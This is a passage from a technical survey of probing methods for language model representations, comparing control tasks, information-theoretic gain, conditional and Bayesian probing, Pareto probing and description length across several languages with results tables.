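The probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment". But in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun where the annotators had chosen the singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined the plural ending and the signs of a proper noun into a category that ELMo itself may not represent.

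The best probe size depends on the encoder. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) tested more than 10,000 combinations of settings on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish, using multilingual BERT. Smaller probes generally did better. But without a weight penalty, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units were more selective than linear probes, whereas on ELMo the linear probes were the most selective. Stopping training before about 24,000 steps could also make the probes worse.

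### Dependency edges need a larger probe

Hewitt and Liang's other task is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barked". For the control task, they randomly choose whether each word type's tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single weight matrix and no hidden layer.

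| Probe | Settings | Real edges | Control edges | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Penalty 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Penalty 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

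Here the larger probes are noticeably more accurate. With default settings, the two-layer MLP beats the bilinear probe by 4.9 points, and with only 50 units it still beats the best bilinear result by 1.8. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract. Their evidence is mainly the two-layer MLP's results, because the one-layer MLP is less accurate than the best bilinear probe once a penalty makes it more selective.

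Ten hidden units were enough for tagging, but Hewitt and Liang chose 50 for edges, so no single capacity suited both tasks. Limiting capacity by training on fewer sentences worked for tagging but considerably reduced accuracy on edges. Dropout of 0.4 gave the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, about twice that of the setting Hewitt and Liang chose for it, although they write that their chosen settings beat dropout in all cases.

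### Which layer of ELMo is better?

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gives higher tagging accuracy than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with default probes, and added an untrained network that takes ELMo's word vectors as input. In each cell, accuracy comes first and selectivity second:

| Representation | Tags, linear | Tags, MLP | Edges, bilinear | Edges, MLP |
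|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 1.6 | 79.9 / −4.3 | 86.5 / −9.0 |
| First layer | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 89.7 / 6.7 | 92.5 / −1.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 8.8 | 84.5 / 6.2 | 89.5 / 1.4 |

With a linear tagging probe, the first layer scores 0.6 points higher than the second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. The control score, which is accuracy minus selectivity, is 71.2 for the first layer and 65.2 for the second, so words are harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer are more accurate because they can use word identity as a clue, not necessarily because that layer represents parts of speech better. Their experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

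Both tagging probes and the MLP edge probe are more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first. The bilinear edge probe is slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 to 6.2), although the paper calls the second layer's advantage consistent across all probes. The choice of probe also reverses one accuracy ranking. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network at tagging by 0.3 points, but with an MLP it loses by 0.1.

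### Control accuracy also depends on the encoder

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this claim on the language model GPT-2. Their own method dispenses with a separate classifier. They append the word in question to its sentence, and GPT-2 predicts a special symbol that stands for the tag. They freeze GPT-2 and train only a prefix of 200 vectors in front of the input. They compared this with an MLP and logistic regression, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights (accuracy in %):

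| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Selectivity | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most on its own, but it also does worst on the random copy of GPT-2. Because a random encoder has learned nothing about grammar, that result suggests that prompting learns the least. Control accuracy also depends on the encoder, since it fell from the original GPT-2 to the random copy by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting.

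The comparison between the two classifiers is less well controlled, because the MLP used a learned mixture of all 12 layers and logistic regression used only the last. Each method also made only one pass through the data, and longer training might have narrowed the gap between the trained and random encoders. But Hewitt and Liang's results support the main point. With the same linear probe, control accuracy is 75.7% on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second.

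A decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz helps to show which comparisons this affects. They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let T be the real label, C the control label and R the representation. A probe's loss on the real task is

L_T = H(T) − I(T; R) + K_T

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the vector, I(T; R) is the amount by which the vector reduces it, and K_T is the extra loss because the probe is not perfect. The control task has the same formula with C in place of T, so subtracting gives

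L_C − L_T = [H(C) − H(T)] + [I(T; R) − I(C; R)] + [K_C − K_T]

A word's control label is drawn at random but then stays fixed, so any vector that identifies the word also determines its label. I(C; R) therefore falls when an encoder loses word identity. Zhu and Rudzicz instead treat I(C; R) as a constant, because they take random labels to be independent of the representation.

For probes trained on the same representation, only the last bracket can vary, so control tasks are still a sound way to choose between, say, 10 and 1,000 hidden units on ELMo's first layer. Between layers or encoders, the middle bracket varies too. Suppose two layers both allow 95% tagging accuracy, but control accuracy is 70% on one and 60% on the other. The second layer's selectivity is ten points higher, perhaps only because that layer preserves less information about which word is which. Reporting both accuracies,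 rather than selectivity alone, lets readers see that the difference comes from control accuracy.

The decomposition applies to loss, and selectivity measured in accuracy can behave differently. Across Zhu and Rudzicz's settings, the rank correlation between the loss and accuracy versions of selectivity was only 0.13 in English and 0.06 in French and Spanish. Switching between them could easily lead a researcher to choose a different probe. Pimentel and colleagues reject restricting probes at all.

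### Selectivity across languages

All three brackets can vary between languages. No study appears to have established how to make selectivity comparable across languages, so the discussion below relies on reasoning from how control tasks work and on some published figures.

A language with many word forms gives the probe more random labels to memorise and fewer examples of each. More of its test words will also be missing from the training data, which lowers the ceiling. If c is 0.95 in one language and 0.80 in another, and g is 0.1 in both, the ceilings are 95.5% and 82%. Probes on two encoders could then have the same tagging accuracy but differ in selectivity by 13.5 points because of vocabulary alone.

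*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) provides figures for six languages. Li and Subramani used the same settings throughout to probe 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. The table gives the linear probe's inflection results at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Control accuracy is calculated from the other two scores, and the number of words per form is calculated from the paper's dataset counts.

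| Language | Word forms | Words per form | Labels | Accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11,720 | 4.7 | 8 | 96.6 | 42.8 | 53.8 |
| Chinese | 11,237 | 3.9 | 4 | 95.1 | 56.4 | 38.7 |
| German | 31,890 | 2.7 | 9 | 94.6 | 40.0 | 54.6 |
| French | 24,485 | 4.7 | 6 | 96.5 | 42.7 | 53.8 |
| Russian | 59,830 | 3.2 | 8 | 97.6 | 30.6 | 67.0 |
| Turkish | 11,680 | 1.8 | 7 | 88.9 | 41.7 | 47.2 |

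Russian leads English by 1.0 point on accuracy and 13.2 on selectivity. The other 12.2 points of the selectivity gap come from the control task, where the Russian probe had five times as many forms to memorise. Chinese has the lowest selectivity, although its accuracy is higher than German's. It has only four labels, which makes random ones easier to guess. Neither the accuracy ranking nor the selectivity ranking is good evidence of how well Qwen encodes inflection in these languages. Repetition alone doesn't predict the control score, since Turkish repeats its forms least but scores close to English on the control task.

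The lexeme results depend even more on the language's word forms. In the Chinese data, 11,237 forms belong to 11,184 lexemes, so almost every form has its own label in both the real task and the control task. Both tasks therefore test nearly the same memorization, and selectivity at the middle layer is −0.1 points, despite 84.4% accuracy. Selectivity rises with the number of forms per lexeme from German (1.3 forms, 10.4 points) through English (1.5, 12.1) and French (1.8, 14.5) to Russian (2.9, 21.8). Turkish is an exception, with 3.1 forms per lexeme and a selectivity of 0.3 points.

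A fairer comparison would give each language the same number of training words, word forms and labels, with similar frequencies for each. The researcher would score both tasks only on test words whose forms occur in training, and repeat the random draw several times. Words that the model splits into pieces need separate treatment because Li and Subramani, like many others, use the vector of the last piece, which may identify a long Turkish word less well than a short English one. However, a Russian sample matched to English, with as few word forms, would leave out much of what makes Russian inflection hard.

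A probe's settings can also affect its selectivity. Li and Subramani find linear probes more selective than MLPs in most cases, but they call Turkish an exception, where an MLP can extract additional signal. On Turkish lexemes at Qwen's middle layer, the MLP's selectivity is higher than the linear probe's (12.8 against 0.3), but its accuracy is lower (63.9% against 87.8%). The MLP did worse on both the real task and the control task, and its selectivity was higher only because it trailed by more on the control. The fixed MLP may have been a bad fit for Turkish, since it had 64 hidden units for thousands of possible labels and the smallest of the six datasets to train on.

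### Recent uses and adaptations

Memorising words cannot help a probe when no word occurs in both the training and the test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, omits control tasks for this reason. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still runs them on some tasks with separate word sequences for training and testing. The control scores on these tasks are negative, so selectivity is higher than the real score. For two other tasks, the length and depth of dependency edges, selectivity is negative at every stage of the model's training because the random labels are easier to decode than the true ones.

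Researchers have also adapted the idea to clues other than word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, study the vectors that a language model computes while it reasons step by step. They insert each vector into a second run, in which the model must answer at once, and label the vector by whether that answer is right. A linear probe predicts the label. Vectors from early in the reasoning lead to right answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position.

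They therefore use two controls. The first gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so the probe can use only how often vectors at each position succeed. They score the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random successful vector above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.836 over 25 reasoning tasks, against 0.615 on the first control and 0.552 on the second, so position explains only a small part of the probe's success.

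The controls also change comparisons between tasks. On Llama, the probe scores 0.879 on a multistep arithmetic task and 0.773 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But selectivity is higher on GSM8K than on the arithmetic task, at 0.219 versus 0.132 with the first control and 0.199 versus 0.180 with the second.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tune the weight penalty for each real probe and reuse it for the matching control probe. This keeps capacity equal, but the penalty that suits the real labels may not suit the random ones. Tuning the control probe separately might raise its score and so lower selectivity. Insufficient tuning can therefore affect the comparison between a task and its control, as it does comparisons between languages.

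## The best probe for each language: the information-theoretic case

Hewitt and Liang recommend giving up a little accuracy for a probe that memorises less. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead recommend looking for the probe that predicts the property best for each language and each representation, however large that probe is. They reason that people usually want a probe to measure how much information a representation holds about a property, and a weak probe underestimates this because it misses some of the information.

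### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone has seen the input. For a label T whose values t have probabilities p(t), it is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Entropy is measured in bits. A choice between noun and verb has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely, and a choice among 16 equally likely tags has an entropy of 4 bits. The 16 tags in the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used have an entropy of only 3.61 bits, because some tags are much more common than others.

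The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the representation R is known. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the unknown true probability p(t | r) of each label t given each vector r. A probe estimates that probability as q(t | r). The probe's cross-entropy, or loss, is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over real examples, where t is the correct label. It is low if the probe gives the correct labels high probability.

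### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

For any one example,

−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

Now average each term over all examples. The left side becomes the cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), and the first term on the right becomes H(T | R). The last term becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones:

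H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + K

K is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty. Subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so that H(T) is 1 bit, and the vectors form two clusters. In one cluster 90% of the words are nouns, and in the other 90% are verbs. The true remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the representation holds 0.53 bits of information. Three probes all guess "noun" in the first cluster and "verb" in the second, but with different confidence:

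| Probability given to the likelier label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The second probe gives the best estimate because it has the lowest cross-entropy. Accuracy can't distinguish the three.

No probe, however large, can give an estimate above 0.53 bits except by luck on a small test set. A probe that memorises accidental features of its training data will tend to be overconfident on new examples, like the third probe, which lowers its estimate. This is a strong argument against the worry that a large probe learns the task by itself. Zhu and Rudzicz still defend that worry, because a low loss can come either from an informative representation or from a well-fitted probe. They are right about the loss, but a better fit can only bring the estimate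 closer to the true amount of information.

### A sentence and its vectors hold the same information

Pimentel and colleagues then draw an awkward conclusion from their own definition. According to the data-processing inequality, applying a fixed function to some data cannot add information about anything else. BERT, which computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, is such a function. If S is the sentence,

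I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, a function also exists that turns the vectors back into the sentence. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S), so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself.

The proof needs every vector to be unique. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, but they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved something close to it for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. With probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last position, both at random initialisation and after training. They also found no collisions in billions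 of comparisons across six models. Their proof covers neither BERT, which reads in both directions, nor rounding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports near-identical vectors for different prompts throughout Llama 3.1 8B when its activations are rounded to 4 bits.

If the assumption holds, perfect probes would find no difference between BERT's layers, between BERT and another encoder of the same kind, or between a trained encoder and one with random weights. The differences that researchers measure with real probes must then come from K. For example, linear probes often show a peak in a model's middle layers, but the true information cannot rise from one layer to the next, since each layer is computed from the one before. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) attributes the peak to the probes' limited capacity.

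Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, looking for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but do not propose a way to measure this.

### What control functions measure

A control task gives the probe random labels. A control function c instead gives it a poorer input, computed from the original representation, and keeps the real labels. The gain is the information lost in the change:

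G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues use control functions to remove context, replacing each BERT vector with one that depends only on the word type, so "love" has the same vector in every sentence. The word is a noun in "love is blind" but can be a verb elsewhere, and only the context shows which. The gain measures how much uncertainty the context removes.

With perfect probes, the gain would equal I(T; S | W), the information about T that the sentence S adds once the word W is known. This quantity is a property of the language, so a language with many ambiguous words would have a higher gain than one with few, even if BERT represented both equally well.

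### BERT and simpler vectors in eleven languages

The experiment uses multilingual BERT and treebanks (grammatically annotated texts) from Universal Dependencies. The two tasks are part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the vectors of a word and of the word it depends on, and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText vectors trained separately for each language, and with "one-hot" vectors, which start out random for each word type and change during training. For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly sampled numbers of layers, hidden sizes and dropout rates. For one-hot vectors they also varied the vector size. They kept the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation data and reported its cross-entropy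 on the test data. Eleven languages, two tasks and three representations required 3,300 probes in total. The probe is therefore tuned separately for each task, and even two representations of the same language can get different probes.

The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits, so lower is better. The gain is fastText's figure minus BERT's, calculated before rounding.

| Language | Training words (tagging) | Tags: BERT | Tags: fastText | Gain | Relations: BERT | Relations: fastText | Gain |
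|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
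| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 |

Whether BERT or fastText does better on tagging depends on the language. BERT is ahead in Czech, Korean, English, Urdu and Marathi, fastText is ahead in five others, and they tie in Telugu. A researcher who tested only English and Korean would conclude that BERT is clearly better, but would conclude the opposite from only Turkish and Tamil. On dependency labelling, BERT is ahead in all eleven languages. It also beats one-hot vectors in every language on both tasks, by 0.22 to 1.27 bits.

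Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT holds at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline, and that tagging may be a poor test of contextual representations because most words are not very ambiguous. The 12% comes from English dependency labelling, where BERT's gain was 0.55 bits and the label's entropy was 4.48 bits. BERT's probe extracted about 16% more information than the fastText probe, which extracted 3.48 bits.

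### The difference between two lower bounds

The negative gains are a warning sign. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors identify the word and so hold everything that the fastText vectors hold. Pimentel and colleagues explain the negative figures by the difficulty of fitting the probes to a finite amount of data. If K_B is the BERT probe's divergence and K_F is the fastText probe's, then

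true gain = estimated gain + K_B − K_F

Each estimate of information is a lower bound, so the difference between two estimates does not bound the true difference. If one representation holds at least 3.0 bits and another at least 2.8, the second may still hold more. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, make the same point about the difference between two cross-entropies. Pimentel and colleagues prove that the true gain lies between the estimated gain minus K_F and the estimated gain plus K_B, but neither K_F nor K_B can be calculated.

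The equation has the same form as the one for tuning shortfalls, with a perfect probe in place of the best probe on the grid. Searching separately for each representation should make both K's smaller, but may not make them equal. In Turkish, leaving aside chance variation in the test set, K_B must exceed K_F by at least 0.13 bits for the true gain to reach zero. Finnish has a negative gain despite having over 160,000 training words, so a fairly large treebank and 50 trials were not enough to remove the problem. The positive gains have the same unknown error, but readers can't detect it from the numbers.

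Figures in the paper's appendix allow a more direct check of the effect of treebank size. Pimentel and colleagues also tested random vectors that stay fixed during training. Like the one-hot vectors, these identify only the word type, so the two representations hold the same information and any difference between their scores is a difference in K. On tagging, the one-hot vectors left less uncertainty in the seven languages with the most training data (0.35 bits against 0.57 in Czech, for example). The fixed vectors did better in the other four, which had the least training data, including Tamil (1.41 against 1.57) and Turkish (0.81 against 0.88).

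Small test sets also add uncertainty. BERT's lead in Marathi tagging, for example, was measured on 412 test words. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, from a small pilot study, how many more examples are needed to distinguish two probing configurations.

Comparing one language with another is harder still, because the amount of information available also differs. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, estimate that a sentence carries about 31 bits of information about its grammatical tree in English, Basque and Tamil but only about 15 in Turkish. They suspect this is because the Turkish sentences are the shortest. A score of 14 bits would then be nearly perfect in Turkish but less than half of what is available in English.

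Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with this by placing each score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. In one test with synthetic data, a probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. The representation had not got worse, since the probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The same calculation could help compare languages, but with real treebanks the ceiling is an estimate from a probe. If the estimate is too low in one language, that language's representation will look better than it is.

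### Is mutual information the right quantity?

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject mutual information as the thing to measure. An encrypted document and its decrypted version hold the same information about the document's topic, yet only the decrypted one is useful to a reader without the key. Mutual information is the same for both because it sets no limit on the computation needed to get from the input to the answer. They conclude that probing should instead measure V-information, the information that a chosen family of probes V, such as linear probes, can extract. Choosing a family then amounts to a hypothesis about how the encoder stores the property.

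They also point out a weakness in how Pimentel and colleagues estimate the gain. One probe receives only the contextual vector and the other only the word vector, so the first is penalised if word identity is hard to read from the contextual vector. Conditional probing gives both probes the word vector, joined to the contextual vector for the first probe and to a vector of zeros for the second.

Conditional probing helps to settle whether the lead of ELMo's first layer on parts of speech comes from word identity, which control tasks had left open. With linear probes and coarse part-of-speech tags, the first layer leads the second by 0.04 bits under the usual comparison (0.20 to 0.16) and by 0.02 under conditional probing (0.22 to 0.20), so about half the lead disappears. The experiment covers only English, but the method would suit Turkish and Finnish tagging, where BERT's negative gains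 may partly reflect the difficulty of recovering the word.

Pimentel later moved towards restricted probes. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* concludes from the earlier theorem that probing "only makes sense with some constraint on probe complexity". It proposes copying the constraint from the model, and its probe is built exactly like one of BERT's attention heads, which combine information from different words. In English, this probe extracted up to 28.0 of the estimated 31.2 bits about the tree.

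### Information for a learner with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, keep the probe unrestricted and limit the data instead. Their measure describes a learner that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a training set d_N of N examples. Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies, which measure the average surprisal of the correct label under the learner's predictions. The learner predicts without the vector in the first term and with it in the second.

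Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can be negative. Suppose two coins are tossed independently, but the learner wrongly assigns probability 2/3 to a match. Its surprise at the second coin is 1 bit if it hasn't seen the first, and averages about 1.085 bits if it has, so the first coin provides −0.085 bits. A negative gain for BERT, which was an error under the earlier definition, can now be a real result. It means that, with this much data, the learner predicts worse with the vector than without it.

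The data-processing inequality no longer applies either, so an encoder can make information more available. If the learner's set of possible distributions includes the true one, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information as N grows, under some technical conditions. The measure may converge to the same value for two encoders but at different speeds, and Pimentel and Cotterell use that speed to measure how easy the information is to extract.

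They tested tagging and dependency labelling in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with 50 runs per task and language. In each run, they chose a training size between one example and the whole treebank, then sampled a probe configuration with up to two hidden layers and used it for every representation. They trained ordinary probes with a weight penalty because the full Bayesian calculation has no exact solution.

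In English dependency labelling, BERT and two related encoders, RoBERTa and ALBERT, gave negative information with few examples, while fastText gave positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to the encoders' long vectors, which make overfitting easy. With plenty of English data, ALBERT was the most informative. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT and fastText were roughly equal on tagging. Random vectors slowly approached fastText as the data grew, as the theory predicts for two representations with the same information.

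This handles unequal treebanks well, because Marathi and English can be compared at 3,000 words each, whereas the earlier experiment compared Marathi at 3,000 words with Czech at over a million. The framework still requires choosing settings, however. The penalty strength is part of the learner's prior, and a configuration shared by all representations may suit fastText's vectors better than BERT's. Plotting the best results across many sampled probes reduces that risk, but the 50 runs were spread over all training sizes, so few probes were tried at any one size.

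### Do control tasks and control functions choose the same probe?

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. Let K_T and K_C again be the probe's divergences on the real task and the control task, and let K_F now be its divergence on the control function's output. The error in the estimated gain is K_T − K_F. If selectivity is measured as a difference in loss, its error is K_T − K_C plus a constant. K_T should be about the same in both errors if the probe's settings are the same. Zhu and Rudzicz also show that K_C and K_F depend only on the labels and the method of randomisation, so the two criteria should favour the same probes.

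The last step requires perfect randomisation, meaning that either the control labels are independent of the vector or the control vectors are independent of the label. Neither original method meets this condition. Hewitt and Liang's random labels are tied to words. The fastText and one-hot control vectors are also tied to words, and a word is a strong clue to its tag. The proof also assumes equal settings for both criteria, whereas Pimentel and colleagues searched for settings separately for each input.

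Zhu and Rudzicz's sweep of more than 10,000 settings gives only weak support for the claim that the two criteria agree. They ranked the settings by selectivity in accuracy, as Hewitt and Liang define it, and by gain in cross-entropy, as Pimentel and colleagues do. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz write that the criteria "highly agree", because these values are similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion. But those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18, so matching them is little evidence of agreement. The paper does not report the most relevant correlation, between the loss versions of both criteria, although the proof is about loss.

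The two criteria agree on some general advice, such as using a small weight penalty, but they could still select different probes. The plots behind this advice show each configuration at its best learning rate, while the correlations cover the whole sweep, which may be why the plots look more consistent. All three languages had at least 177,000 training words, so it is unknown how closely the criteria agree on a treebank as small as the Marathi one.

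## Scores that cover many probe sizes

Selectivity and gain are ways to choose a single probe. Three other methods are meant to score a representation without relying on one probe setting. Pareto probing trains probes of many sizes and scores them together. Minimum description length probing trains a probe on growing amounts of data and adds up its errors. A Bayesian method averages over all the weights a probe could have and chooses a probe for each representation. Each method still requires some choices, which matter most when comparing languages.

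### Pareto probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough on its own. By the mutual-information argument, searching for the most accurate probe measures the information in the sentence, not anything about the encoder. Searching for the simplest probe favours vectors that merely identify the word, because a very simple tagger can use little else.

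Pimentel and colleagues plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep each one unless another is both simpler and more accurate. If one probe scores 94% at complexity 50 and another scores 93% at complexity 60, they drop the second. They keep a third that scores 95% at complexity 90, because it is more accurate than the first. The remaining probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, gives one number per representation, though they advise always showing the curve as well.

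They measure complexity in two ways. The first applies to linear probes and uses the weight matrix W. Its rank is the number of independent directions in the vector that the probe can use. Its nuclear norm, ‖W‖\*, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly W responds along each direction. To get probes with different norms, they vary λ in the training objective

−Σ log p(t | h) + λ‖W‖\*

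where t is the correct label and h the vector. The second way works for any probe. They shuffle the labels among all the words in the training data, train the probe, and record its accuracy on those same words. A high score means that the probe can memorise a lot. In a control task, by contrast, each word type keeps one random label, and the score comes from test words.

The experiments cover part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each combination of language, task and representation, they involved training 50 linear probes with different norm penalties, 50 linear probes with different rank limits, and 50 probes with zero to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units.

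In English tagging, one-hot vectors give the highest accuracy when the probe is simple, as measured by its nuclear norm, but the contextual encoder ALBERT gives the highest when the probe is complex. The ranking of the two therefore depends on how strongly the researcher penalizes the nuclear norm.

However, the one-hot vectors' lead may be partly due to the complexity measure. Training adjusts these vectors, so they are in effect part of the probe, yet neither the norm nor the rank includes their parameters. Fixed random vectors hold the same information, but in English their area under the nuclear norm is 0.63, compared with 0.85 for one-hot vectors. Under the shuffled-label measure, which reflects anything that helps the probe memorise, both have an area of 0.70.

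The choice of measure also affects the comparison between multilingual BERT and fastText. These are the areas for tagging:

| Language | Norm: BERT | Norm: fastText | Rank: BERT | Rank: fastText | Shuffled: BERT | Shuffled: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
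| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

BERT leads in English and fastText leads in Turkish on all three measures. In the other three languages, the result depends on the measure.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging is too easy to show what contextual encoders add. A lookup table that gives each word its most common tag scores 86% in English and 83% in Turkish. They propose full dependency parsing instead, which resembles Hewitt and Liang's dependency-edge task. With shuffled labels as the complexity measure, BERT's area for parsing in English is 0.57 and fastText's is 0.40. BERT also leads in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText is slightly ahead in Marathi (0.27 to 0.25).

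The area also depends on the range of complexity it covers. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues cut it off at 400 for tagging and dependency labelling. In an invented example, one representation allows 85% accuracy at every norm, while another allows 70% below a norm of 100 and 90% above it. With a cut-off at 200, the areas are 0.85 and 0.80, so the first representation scores higher. At 400 they tie, and at 600 the second scores higher, with 0.87.

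Areas are hard to compare between languages. In tagging with BERT, the area for Marathi is 0.11 lower than for English when complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, but 0.29 lower with the shuffled-label measure. The larger gap is probably due to the small Marathi treebank, since a probe can memorise shuffled labels more easily when there are fewer of them. The same architecture then counts as more complex in Marathi than in English, which shrinks the area even if BERT represents both languages equally well.

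### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as sending data. A sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels, which it must transmit in as few bits as possible. Sending a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the total number of bits is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the labels instead of averaged.

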